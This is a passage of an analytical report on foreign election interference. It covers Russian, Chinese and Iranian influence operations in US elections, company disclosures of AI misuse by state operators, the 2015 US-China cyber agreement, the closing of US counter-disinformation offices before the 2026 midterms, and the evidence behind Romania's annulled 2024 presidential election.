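The United States never accepted the exchange, so Russia's conduct in 2024 did not break it. But that conduct is good evidence that an unverified pledge would have done little to restrain Russia. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) called Russia the most active foreign threat to the election and said it was supporting Trump against Kamala Harris. Russia's channels included RT, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, a Russian non-profit under American sanctions. Russia also backed congressional candidates it expected to oppose aid to Ukraine.

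Iran worked against Trump. Its hackers stole material from his campaign and sent it to people then associated with Biden's campaign and to American media. Iranian operators also used AI to write articles in English and Spanish for fake news sites.

Russia made more AI content about the election than Iran or China, including text, images, audio and video, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). China used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies did not link this to any operation meant to affect an election result. An ODNI official quoted by Connecticut Public (2024) called AI an "accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool".

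Microsoft's figures support that judgment. In September 2024 Russian operators released a video in which an AI-made imitation of Harris's voice said Trump would not "even die with dignity". It got tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent posted it. Storm-1516, a Russian group, staged an interview in which a paid performer claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. That video received millions of impressions. In October a video accusing Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault got nearly five million views in under 24 hours. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence, but other researchers were unsure how, or how much, it had been manipulated.

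The early September update had found no foreign attempt to interfere in the voting itself. On election day, though, hoax bomb threats briefly closed some polling places, and the FBI said many appeared to come from Russian email domains. Anyone can register such an address, so the domains do not prove that the Russian government sent the threats.

*America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, concluded that American officials, companies and researchers appeared to have thwarted all three countries. A simpler explanation for China's failure is that hardly anyone noticed its posts.

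### How company reports became a check on governments

AI and software companies look for influence operations mainly because the operators break their terms of use, and they publish what they find partly to warn other companies. Microsoft was not trying to verify Xi's assurance, and no agreement gave companies the job of monitoring states. But their reports contain details that intelligence agencies tend to keep secret, such as the names of targets and examples of posts, and companies can publish them whether or not a government is willing to accuse another.

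OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, of June 2025, covers ten operations that the company had disrupted, including scams and hacking. OpenAI judged that four of them probably originated in China. In one, which it called "Sneer Review", operators used ChatGPT to write posts and then comments replying to them, so that the posts seemed to have started a conversation. They published these on TikTok, X, Facebook and Reddit. They also had ChatGPT write an internal performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI's investigators found that the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched this description.

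The same report describes another operation, probably Russian, that posted in German about the federal election of February 2025, criticised NATO and supported the far-right party AfD. Another set of accounts, probably Chinese, posted on both sides of the US debate over tariffs.

In each case, the investigators searched public platforms for text the model had produced. A match links the public post to the private request, which only the company can see.

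The method has large gaps. Tracing accounts to China does not show that the Chinese state, the subject of Xi's promise, directed them. The company saw only the part of an operation that passed through its own products. It alone decides which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, writes that such reports from technology firms and independent monitors offer "a glimpse" of changing tactics, which seems roughly accurate.

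The biggest gap is downloadable open-weight models, since a company cannot ban or report on users whose prompts it never receives. In September 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, reported that the Russian network it calls CopyCop was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. The network included DC Weekly, which had used an OpenAI model to rewrite its stories in 2023. Recorded Future could still find the operation because the network had to publish somewhere, and analysts traced at least 200 new websites created since March 2025, though they could not see the prompts behind them.

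Company reports are better evidence that a state broke a promise than that it kept one. If the reports stopped mentioning China, China might have stopped interfering, or its operators might have moved to models that nobody else can monitor. That question had not yet arisen by October 2026, when people familiar with American intelligence were saying that Russia, China and Iran were all active around the midterms, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026).

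### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

Investigators did have to interpret a silence of this kind after September 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. That agreement is the nearest precedent for Xi's assurance on elections, because the same leader promised to restrain the same security apparatus, and it left a much better record.

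The United States had pressured China first. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including US Steel and Westinghouse. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from what they stole. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of security, to Washington for several days of talks, and the two leaders announced the agreement on 25 September.

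Both sides still considered spying for national security acceptable, so the agreement did not cover the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which American officials blamed on China. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a regular ministerial dialogue to review how well this worked.

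In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or in China's interests. It counted about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, after the agreement. American intelligence broadly agreed, reporting in its worldwide threat assessment of early 2018 that Chinese cyber activity was continuing at significantly lower volumes than before the agreement.

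But FireEye's figures had started falling in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders made their promise. Several explanations fit that timing:

- American pressure had begun with the charges of May 2014, so the threat of punishment may have worked before the agreement existed.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which probably stopped some officers from hacking companies for private profit.
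- Security firms had been exposing Chinese groups in detail since 2013, so the groups may have abandoned tools that no longer worked.
- Better hackers at the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, may have taken over from the military, in which case some of the fall was only a fall in what FireEye could detect.

FireEye attributed the decline to military reform, exposure and American action, and described the remaining activity as more focused. Another company, CrowdStrike, had reported that hackers it associated with the Chinese government tried to break into one of its customers the day after the announcement. Over three weeks it saw attempts on seven technology and pharmaceutical companies. CrowdStrike blocked them, so nobody can be sure what the hackers would have taken, and a few weeks may not have been enough for orders to reach every unit. The evidence best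 supports the view that hacking fell but did not stop, and that the agreement was one of the causes.

The reduction did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to hack firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which could give them access to those companies' data. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's commitment. China denied the accusation.

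American officials could make that finding because the 2015 promise had a public text and the victims were companies whose computers recorded the break-ins. Xi's assurance on elections had neither advantage, and no report of it mentions a threatened penalty, although the 2018 order on election sanctions was still in effect. The threat of a penalty for commercial theft also deterred China less by late 2018. The United States had already put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, so China had less reason to think that keeping the agreement would spare it from punishment.

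## The American withdrawal from joint defence and the 2026 midterms

Much of the official evidence about what Russia and China did in 2024 came from the American government, which published regular updates before the vote. It had also promised to help other countries defend themselves. By September 2025 it had withdrawn those promises and closed or cut back most of the offices that would have carried them out.

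### The 2024 framework and the memoranda

On 18 January 2024 the State Department published its Framework to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation, a state's promise of defence. The framework listed five areas in which governments should act together: national strategies; responsible institutions; staff and technical tools; support for civil society, independent media and researchers; and work in international bodies. It covered information manipulation by foreign states in general, not only in elections, and set no figures or deadlines.

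Britain and Canada joined the United States in a statement on 16 February 2024, the day the technology companies signed the Munich accord. No company was a party to the statement. In it, the three governments called foreign information manipulation a threat to national security and said it was time to build a coalition of like-minded countries against it.

The coalition consisted mostly of bilateral memoranda of understanding between the United States and other countries. The *Financial Times* later counted 22 countries in Europe and Africa, excluding Japan and South Korea, which had signed similar documents in December 2023. Broadly, the two sides agreed to work together in the framework's five areas and towards a common way of identifying and exposing foreign operations. Such a memorandum usually records two governments' intentions and creates no legal duty, so either can end it by telling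 the other.

A country with few analysts could gain a good deal from such an arrangement, because American agencies can see servers, payments and intercepted messages that it cannot. It is hard to say how much the memoranda achieved in the short time they were in effect, because the framework did not require anyone to publish results.

### The closures

The reversal began before Donald Trump returned to office and took less than nine months.

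| Date | Office or agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | Global Engagement Center, the State Department's counter-disinformation office | Its legal authority ran out after Congress failed to renew it; a smaller office took over some of its work |
| 5 February 2025 | Foreign Influence Task Force at the FBI | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it |
| 14 February 2025 | Election work at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | The acting director paused it for a review, and deep cuts followed |
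| 16 April 2025 | The Global Engagement Center's successor | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it |
| 20 August 2025 | Foreign Malign Influence Center at ODNI | Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that other offices would take over its core functions |
| Early September 2025 | The memoranda | The State Department told European partners that it was ending them |

Bondi disbanded the task force in a memorandum to Justice Department staff on the day she took office. According to the Brennan Center, the first Trump administration had created the task force after Russia's 2016 campaign, and it had shared information with state and local officials and social media companies. The Brennan Center also notes that the Foreign Malign Influence Center had helped uncover an Iranian-backed operation against Trump.

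CISA's work was the most practical. According to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm* (2025), the agency had warned state and local officials about foreign threats since 2018, shown them how to protect polling places, and rehearsed responses to bomb threats and sudden disinformation campaigns. *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the administration cut about 1,000 of the agency's employees and took $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them dedicated to helping state and local election officials. Not all of those employees worked on elections. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* puts the number of election-focused workers cut across the government in the thousands.

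The *Financial Times* reported on 8 September 2025 that the United States had ended the memoranda. James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center under Joe Biden, called the decision unilateral disarmament. No partner is known to have accused the United States of breaking a promise, and such an accusation would have had little basis.

### The administration's reasons

The administration mainly argued that this work had led to the censorship of Americans. Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 accused the Biden administration of using the fight against "misinformation" to pressure platforms into suppressing speech. Rubio said the State Department's office had cost more than $50 million a year and had spent millions silencing Americans. Vice President JD Vance criticised European governments on similar grounds in Munich in February 2025.

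The complaint had some basis. During the 2020 election, CISA had forwarded to platforms posts that election officials considered false, many of them written by Americans. The Global Engagement Center had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that also rated several American conservative news sites as risky places to advertise. The State Department replied that its money had paid for work abroad.

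Foreign propaganda is also hard to separate from domestic opinion in practice. Darren Linvill, who tracks it at Clemson University, told NPR that Russian operators try to attach themselves to stories already circulating among Americans (*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, 2026). An official who flags such a story may therefore be flagging the sincere views of many citizens.

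In *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the order against the officials without deciding whether their contacts with the platforms had been lawful. It ruled by six to three that the states and individuals who had sued could not show that government pressure on the platforms was likely to harm them.

The best argument against the administration's decision is that it ended much more than the work the administration had complained about. The government could have forbidden officials to ask platforms to take down Americans' posts and kept the work that removes no posts, such as telling voters that a video came from Russia or briefing county clerks about bomb threats.

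Gabbard also argued that the Foreign Malign Influence Center duplicated work done elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Merging overlapping offices can be sensible if someone still does the work, but the Brennan Center found that the result was fragmentation. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported in May that outsiders had not known for months whether ODNI had put anyone in charge of election threats for the midterms. When ODNI named two officials, its spokesperson said the office was providing briefings "on par with efforts traditionally carried out during election years".

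Gabbard also accused the Biden administration of using the center to justify suppressing its opponents. Democrats now make a similar accusation against Trump. In a letter of 2 July 2026, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) objected to a reported White House effort to declassify intelligence in support of debunked theories about the 2020 election. If either side is right, the intelligence agencies need better protection from political pressure, and moving analysts to other offices does not provide it.

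### Who warned Congress, the states and voters

The first signs of a change in 2026 were omissions by the intelligence agencies. In February, Senator Padilla's office (2026) released a letter repeating an unanswered request to ODNI for a briefing on foreign election threats. In March, the agencies' annual assessment of worldwide threats left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). When Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, asked Gabbard about this at a hearing, she said the agencies were looking for any sign of a foreign threat to the midterms, but "so far, there has been none."

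That may have been an accurate account of what the agencies had found by then, eight months before the vote. But not all the parts of government responsible for looking for interference were in place. On 28 April General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, told senators he did not know whether the two bodies' joint Election Security Group had been set up, according to an opinion article in the Miami Herald. The NSA had named an election lead, according to a CNN story carried by KION, a Californian television station.

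Senator Warner's office (2026) said that by June a group of senators had still received no intelligence reports on threats to election security. The following month, the House Democrats said ODNI had given their committee one briefing, for staff only, and no finished analysis that all its members could read. These accounts are hard to reconcile with ODNI's statement that its briefings matched those of earlier election years, unless most of the briefings went to other people.

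The House Democrats also accused the agencies of breaking a law that requires a report on election vulnerabilities and foreign intelligence threats at least 180 days before a regular federal election. The deadline passed on 7 May 2026, and the committee had not received the report by July. The letter comes from one party, but if its claim were false, ODNI could easily disprove it by producing the report.

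County and state officials had less information too. In January CNN (2026) reported that they did not know whether the FBI and CISA would keep giving them classified briefings, which one official described as "illuminating". CISA did not answer the question directly, but said it had issued 38 joint cybersecurity advisories since January 2025 and would keep election officials informed. Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, described states setting up their own arrangements by July. Swenson reported that some election officials paid private firms for services.

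CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote and more than a month later than Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had promised. The plan listed services for election officials and covered hacked voter databases, software flaws, insiders and bomb threats. Mullin said the government would implement it in full. Election officials called the administration's efforts too little, too late.

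On 1 November, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). The intelligence agencies were still tracking Russia, China and Iran, so the main problem was getting their findings to election officials. In earlier federal elections, CISA had set up a war room and updated reporters every few hours. This time the agency would be "largely absent", according to the *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

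Voters also lost a source of official warnings. In October 2024, the FBI, ODNI and CISA publicly blamed Russian operators for a fake video that seemed to show someone tearing up Trump ballots in Pennsylvania, one day after it appeared. Two years later, when similar videos were used to attack two Senate candidates, CISA did not respond to a request for comment, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026). Academics, security companies and journalists told the public about the videos.

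The closest thing to an official warning came on 21 October, when two opposition politicians, Warner and Jim Himes (the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee), described a new classified assessment to reporters. They said Russia was trying to harm their party and weaken confidence in the election, and that China, Iran and North Korea were active too (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Both men had read the assessment, but Republican voters had reason to discount what they said about it. A statement from the intelligence agencies would probably have carried more weight.

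### What Russia, China and Iran did with AI

Researchers and companies documented several operations in enough detail for others to examine them.

| Operation | Who identified it | Part played by AI | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault | Clemson University, Graphika and Alethea, which attributed them to Russia's Storm-1516 | Probably AI-made | More than 1.3 million views for one post |
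| Fake newscast attacking Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio | Linvill, who thought Storm-1516 the likely source | Some manipulation; "fairly low-tech" | Copies still online on 27 October |
| Celebrities telling people not to vote for Democrats | Bot Blocker, which attributed them to Russia's Matryoshka network | Deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher | Up to hundreds of thousands of views, artificially inflated |
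| Articles placed in online news outlets around the world | OpenAI, which attributed them to Iranian operators | ChatGPT refined articles and pitches | A dozen outlets; mostly about the Iran war, sometimes about American politics |

The Talarico videos show how such an operation works. According to NPR, an account with few followers, created the month before, posted two of them on X on 20 October. Its profile listed a location in the United States, but X warned that the account might be hiding its real location. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. One of these accounts had previously advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

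By the end of the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had removed their posts. X had signed the Munich accord, but the accord had expired, and X acted under its own rules. MPR News reported that copies of the videos were still circulating a week later.

AI made only part of this operation possible. Linvill says Storm-1516 often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. Without AI, the group could still have hired an actor, as it did for its hit-and-run story about Kamala Harris. It would have needed the bots and the large accounts either way.

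The attribution is reasonably strong, but no government has publicly tested it. Linvill found that accounts sharing the new videos had shared earlier Storm-1516 material, and several groups reached the same conclusion. The Russian embassy did not comment, and Russia has previously denied interfering. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that others have linked Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence, a stronger claim than that its operators are Russian.

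View counts can overstate how many people saw a post. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that posts by Russian bots on X could reach 200,000 views in an hour and then stop gaining views. The posts got almost no likes or reposts, so the celebrity deepfakes may have reached very few people. The Talarico video probably reached more, because accounts with established followings spread it, but nobody has shown how many of its views were real or whether it changed any votes.

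China's activity is much harder to assess. Drozdiak quotes an anonymous person familiar with American intelligence as saying that China-backed operators had targeted particular races relevant to China policy. Himes also said that China was making targeted efforts, but neither named a race or a candidate. Microsoft and ODNI had both been much more specific about China in 2024. A Chinese embassy spokesperson told Drozdiak that China opposes spreading disinformation for political purposes, but outsiders have little evidence to test that statement for 2026.

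Trump did not publicly raise his accusation about the 2020 election when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. Xi's reported 2023 assurance covered only the 2024 election, so Chinese interference in the 2026 midterms could not break it.

Some of the most alarming reports before the vote were warnings about what might happen. Officials and researchers feared that foreign operators would use AI systems to plan whole campaigns against the midterms, from choosing an audience to distributing the material. Drozdiak's sources were not sure that anyone was doing so. An analyst at FDD, a Washington think tank, argued that Russia would probably use such methods in the United States because it had used them in Europe. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not evidence that Russia was running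 such a campaign against the midterms.

Another fear was that operators would fill the web with material for chatbots to repeat. CASM Technology, a research company, found that chatbots had cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. The research shows that the technique can work, but does not establish that Russia used it to reach midterm voters. Some chatbots repeated the Talarico accusation, but they may have picked it up from posts already spreading.

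Officials saw no sign of attacks on the voting itself. Himes said that nothing suggested "either the capability or the intent to do interference", while describing a "robust influence environment". He was using the agencies' narrow definition of interference. Under the broader definition, the Storm-1516 videos also count as interference, if the attribution is right.

### Since 3 November

On election day in 2026, an election security center reported only limited threats (DiMolfetta, 2026). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one polling place in Ohio, and faulty equipment in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. There were fewer bomb threats than in 2024, when polling places received more than 200 on and after election day, according to testimony from the Brennan Center (2026).

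A calm election day suggests that the loss of federal help did not cause a visible disaster at the polls. It reveals little about influence operations, whose effects would not show up as a broken machine or an evacuated building. It also does not show that CISA's old work was unnecessary, because states had bought replacements for some of it and foreign governments may never have planned to attack the voting system.

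By early December 2026 the intelligence agencies had apparently published no assessment of foreign activity in the midterms. Executive Order 13848 gives them until 18 December, 45 days after the election, to complete the classified assessment. After the 2018 midterms, Dan Coats, then the intelligence director, kept the full assessment secret but released a short public summary. Good Morning America quoted him as saying that Russia, China, Iran and others had run influence campaigns. A similar statement about 2026 would confirm or correct much of what is now reported only by Democrats, anonymous sources and private researchers.

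The precedent from 2024 is discouraging. The agencies' classified assessment of that election is dated 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office. House Democrats say a statute requires the agencies to publish a suitably redacted version within 60 days of the end of a federal election cycle, and they complained in July 2026 that none had appeared. If the 60 days run from election day, they ended on 4 January 2025, so the delay began under Biden. The Trump administration then left the assessment unpublished for at least another seventeen months.

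The United States broke no promise by leaving the memoranda, because they created no duty to stay. Any partner that had relied on American analysts still lost their help, but a count of broken promises would not include that loss. The duty to publish the report, by contrast, is set by law, so missing the deadline is a breach with a clear date. The report is still unpublished, but the law has given Congress a specific breach to complain about.

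The unpublished assessment also matters for judging other governments. Two months after the House Democrats' letter, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described its findings, citing anonymous sources. The agencies had found no successful interference in the presidential election, judged Russia's influence campaign the most significant, and concluded that China had targeted specific races. The finding about China bears directly on whether Xi kept his word to Biden, but for now the public has one sentence about it, from people who were not authorised to discuss the assessment. A published version might identify the races and explain how confident the agencies were that the Chinese state was responsible.

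## Proving interference in Romania in 2024 and Moldova in 2025

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election two days before the runoff. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, France's agency for foreign digital interference, called it the first major democratic election in Europe to have its results annulled over suspected foreign interference. Less than ten months later, neighbouring Moldova elected a parliament despite a Russian campaign that journalists and researchers had publicly described before the vote. Romania's authorities acted late, and their evidence was weakest on who was responsible. Moldova's authorities had better evidence sooner, and they needed less of it because they weren't trying to cancel an election.

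### From the first round to the rerun

Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian far-right independent, told the electoral authority that his campaign had cost nothing. In early November 2024 he polled below 1%. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), he was polling at 10.6% a few days before the vote and came first on 24 November with 22.94%.

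Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first-round result. The Court ordered a recount, and on 2 December it confirmed the result and let the runoff planned for 8 December go ahead. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes that the security services had given to the country's defence council the week before. On 6 December the judges unanimously annulled the whole election on their own initiative, according to the case database Election Judgments. Romanians abroad had already started voting in the runoff. *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning".

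Romania reran the election in May 2025. The electoral bureau had refused to register Georgescu, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round with 41% of the vote but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest. TikTok still had fake accounts. Over five weeks before the rerun, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 that impersonated candidates or parties.

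### What the declassified notes contained

Romania's domestic intelligence service, SRI, reported in a note that 25,000 TikTok accounts directly associated with Georgescu's campaign had become very active two weeks before the vote. The same note gives much smaller figures from TikTok, which had found 1,183 accounts using one campaign hashtag in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people who supported him voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had posted his name with a set string of emojis in 2,912 comments, nearly a quarter of which came from his own official account. SRI did not explain how these figures fit with its count of 25,000.

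The Interior Ministry's findings supported the case for annulment even less. Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), a summary by the state news agency, shows that the ministry had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, the day of the first round. Interest in the campaign's hashtags had risen steeply from 13 November, but the jump to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November.

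The Romanian Intelligence Service also counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, launched from computers in over 33 countries. It judged in *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) that the scale and methods pointed to a state-sponsored attacker, but acknowledged that it did not yet have "any clear data on the attacker" or on the effect. Stolen logins had turned up on Russian cybercrime sites, but this does not show who took them. The agency that runs the vote-counting network found no sign that anyone had compromised voting data.

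None of the notes showed that Russia ran the TikTok campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes how Russia interferes in elections generally and calls Romania a priority target, but it never names Georgescu. SRI's second note, apparently relaying TikTok's analysis, says the accounts were "allegedly coordinated by a state actor" but doesn't name the state. A few lines later, it reports that TikTok thought the accounts were basically coordinated volunteers. Two weeks after the annulment, the Foreign Intelligence Service was still the only Romanian institution to have explicitly mentioned Russian interference, according to Romania Insider's *Russia launched cyberattacks against Romania trying to influence electoral process*.

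Critics quickly noticed these gaps. Brussels Signal's opinion article *Zero evidence* (2025) argued that the documents gave no real basis for talk of a Russian attack and did not even suggest foreign funding. That is a fair reading of the notes. The article is less convincing when it mocks SRI for listing 797 accounts that were supposedly older than TikTok. TikTok absorbed the accounts of an earlier app, Musical.ly, in 2018, so a TikTok account can be older than the brand.

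### How the promotion worked

The evidence of coordination is much better than the evidence that Russia directed it, and some of it does not depend on the intelligence services. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) found spikes of activity on Telegram and TikTok before Georgescu's rise. The main Telegram channel, Propagator, had 1,088 subscribers on the day of the vote.

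According to VIGINUM, organisers posted ready-made videos on Telegram and Discord and told their followers to re-edit each one slightly so that TikTok would treat it as original. Followers also left comments with Georgescu's name, chosen hashtags and emojis under popular posts, including those of rival candidates. TikTok's recommendation system treated the burst of activity as a growing trend and began showing his videos to people who had never looked for them. The Romanian news site Recorder later tested this weakness by using a few thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok profile a million views, and TikTok soon began suggesting the profile to real users.

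A second audience came from about 130 influencers, most with no known political leanings, who posted videos urging people to vote and describing the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. An influencer with 20,000 followers typically earned about €80, and most of the videos carried no notice that they were paid for.

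TikTok has since reported removing six covert networks that targeted Romanians between September and December 2024, according to InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site. It removed the largest, with more than 27,000 accounts, only in December, after the first round. According to VIGINUM, TikTok said this network mainly promoted AUR and supported Georgescu only "to a lesser extent". The clearest link to the Russian state involved just 11 accounts, which targeted Romania and Moldova. TikTok removed them in November 2024 because it believed they were associated with Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok reports on intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*.

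Romania's electoral bureau had ordered the removal of Georgescu's unmarked campaign material from the internet on 20 November. Two days later, TikTok confirmed that it had blocked the posts in Romania. SRI said Romanians could still see them on election day. It also said TikTok had treated his videos as entertainment while filtering his rivals' videos as political. TikTok called it "categorically false" that it had treated his account differently. The European Commission opened proceedings against the company in December.

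### Who paid

The largest known sponsor was Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer who used the name "bogpr". In the month before the vote, he sent $381,000 through TikTok's gift system to accounts promoting Georgescu. Police arrested him in March 2025, and prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet. Wherever the money came from, that amount is hard to reconcile with Georgescu's declared budget of zero.

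The influencer campaign looked more like a Russian operation at first, because the Interior Ministry had noticed that part of the influencers' script matched one used to promote a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova. In December 2024, the Romanian site Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party had paid for the campaign. The party was in the governing coalition, and Iohannis had led it before he became president. Euronews (2024) reports that Snoop.ro's source worked at the tax authority, which had traced the spending, and that the party had hired an agency called Kensington Communication.

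Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. It said in Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* that somebody had changed its hashtag from "balance and sincerity" to "balance and verticality" on FameUp, the Romanian marketplace through which it hired the influencers. FameUp named two other clients, Progresia and Fundament, but VIGINUM found no trace of either online. If Snoop.ro is right, a governing party paid for videos that someone else turned to Georgescu's advantage. That would remove one reason to suspect foreign money, but would not explain who changed the hashtag or organised the comments.

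A foreign connection can easily mislead. In another case, a South African firm, FA Agency, had offered influencers €1,000 to share a pro-Georgescu video. *Le Monde* found that the firm was a front for a company that markets online casinos, and VIGINUM's technical checks linked both to an advertising agency in Kyiv whose head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. VIGINUM concluded that the campaign's sponsor remained unknown.

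### AI's part in the Romanian case

The Court objected to Georgescu's use of non-transparent digital technologies "as well as artificial intelligence", according to OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Warsaw think tank. Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process* (2025) also lists the improper use of AI among the Court's findings.

The notes contain almost no evidence of AI interference. AI does not come up in either of SRI's notes, or in Agerpres' summary of the notes from the Interior Ministry and the telecommunications service. The Foreign Intelligence Service discussed AI only as one of Russia's general methods, with uses such as making content quickly, faking videos of inconvenient candidates and tailoring propaganda to individuals, and gave no example from Georgescu's campaign. VIGINUM attributed everything in its description of the campaign to people and fake accounts.

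The judges may have meant TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning and which the campaign exploited. In that sense AI mattered a great deal, but it was the platform's own AI. Nobody has identified a deepfake that helped Georgescu win the first round. Someone may have used a chatbot to write comments, but no investigator has published evidence of it. TikTok had signed the Munich accord, but full compliance would have made little difference, because the influencers were real people posting real videos.

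### When a court may annul an election

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked its constitutional advisers, the Venice Commission, when a court may cancel an election. The Commission declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case, but the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) set out a general standard with several parts:

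- The court needs clearly established facts that prove serious irregularities.
- The irregularities must be significant enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The threshold is high, but the court does not need proof that they actually did, which would be "too high a hurdle".
- The decision must specify the violations and the evidence. It must not rest solely on classified intelligence, which can only provide context.
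- Annulment must do less harm than accepting the flawed result.

The Venice Commission said that a court acting on its own initiative, as Romania's did, has to show why the evidence convinced it. The Commission also found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment. It added that online success does not show that a candidate broke any rule, but accepted that foreign interference can distort an election as badly as a candidate's breach of the rules.

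By that standard the Romanian ruling looks weak on evidence. The notes Iohannis declassified gave the public the services' conclusions but not the data behind them. According to Dobrescu's summary, the Court held that Georgescu broke the campaign finance law, but also said that his declaration of zero "raises suspicions" of a breach. Suspicion falls short of a clearly established fact, although the payments from Peșchir have since made the case for a finance breach look much stronger.

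The ruling is stronger on whether the campaign could have affected the result. Georgescu led the third-placed candidate by nearly four percentage points, so the campaign would have had to win him a lot of votes to put him in the runoff. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a small effect could have changed who faced him. However, Romanian law seems to require more than a possibility. The Venice Commission lists Romania among the countries where a court must find that irregularities more likely than not affected the result.

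The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH argued in *Venice Commission* that the annulment violated several democratic standards. Lawyers still disagree about this, and *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) places the ruling somewhere between constitutional guardianship and judicial overreach.

### Did the annulment do more harm than the interference?

In Munich on 14 February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice president, made the best-known political case against the annulment. He agreed that Russia was wrong to buy advertisements to influence an election. But he said Romania had acted on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency, and that if "a few hundred thousand dollars of digital advertising" could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong to begin with.

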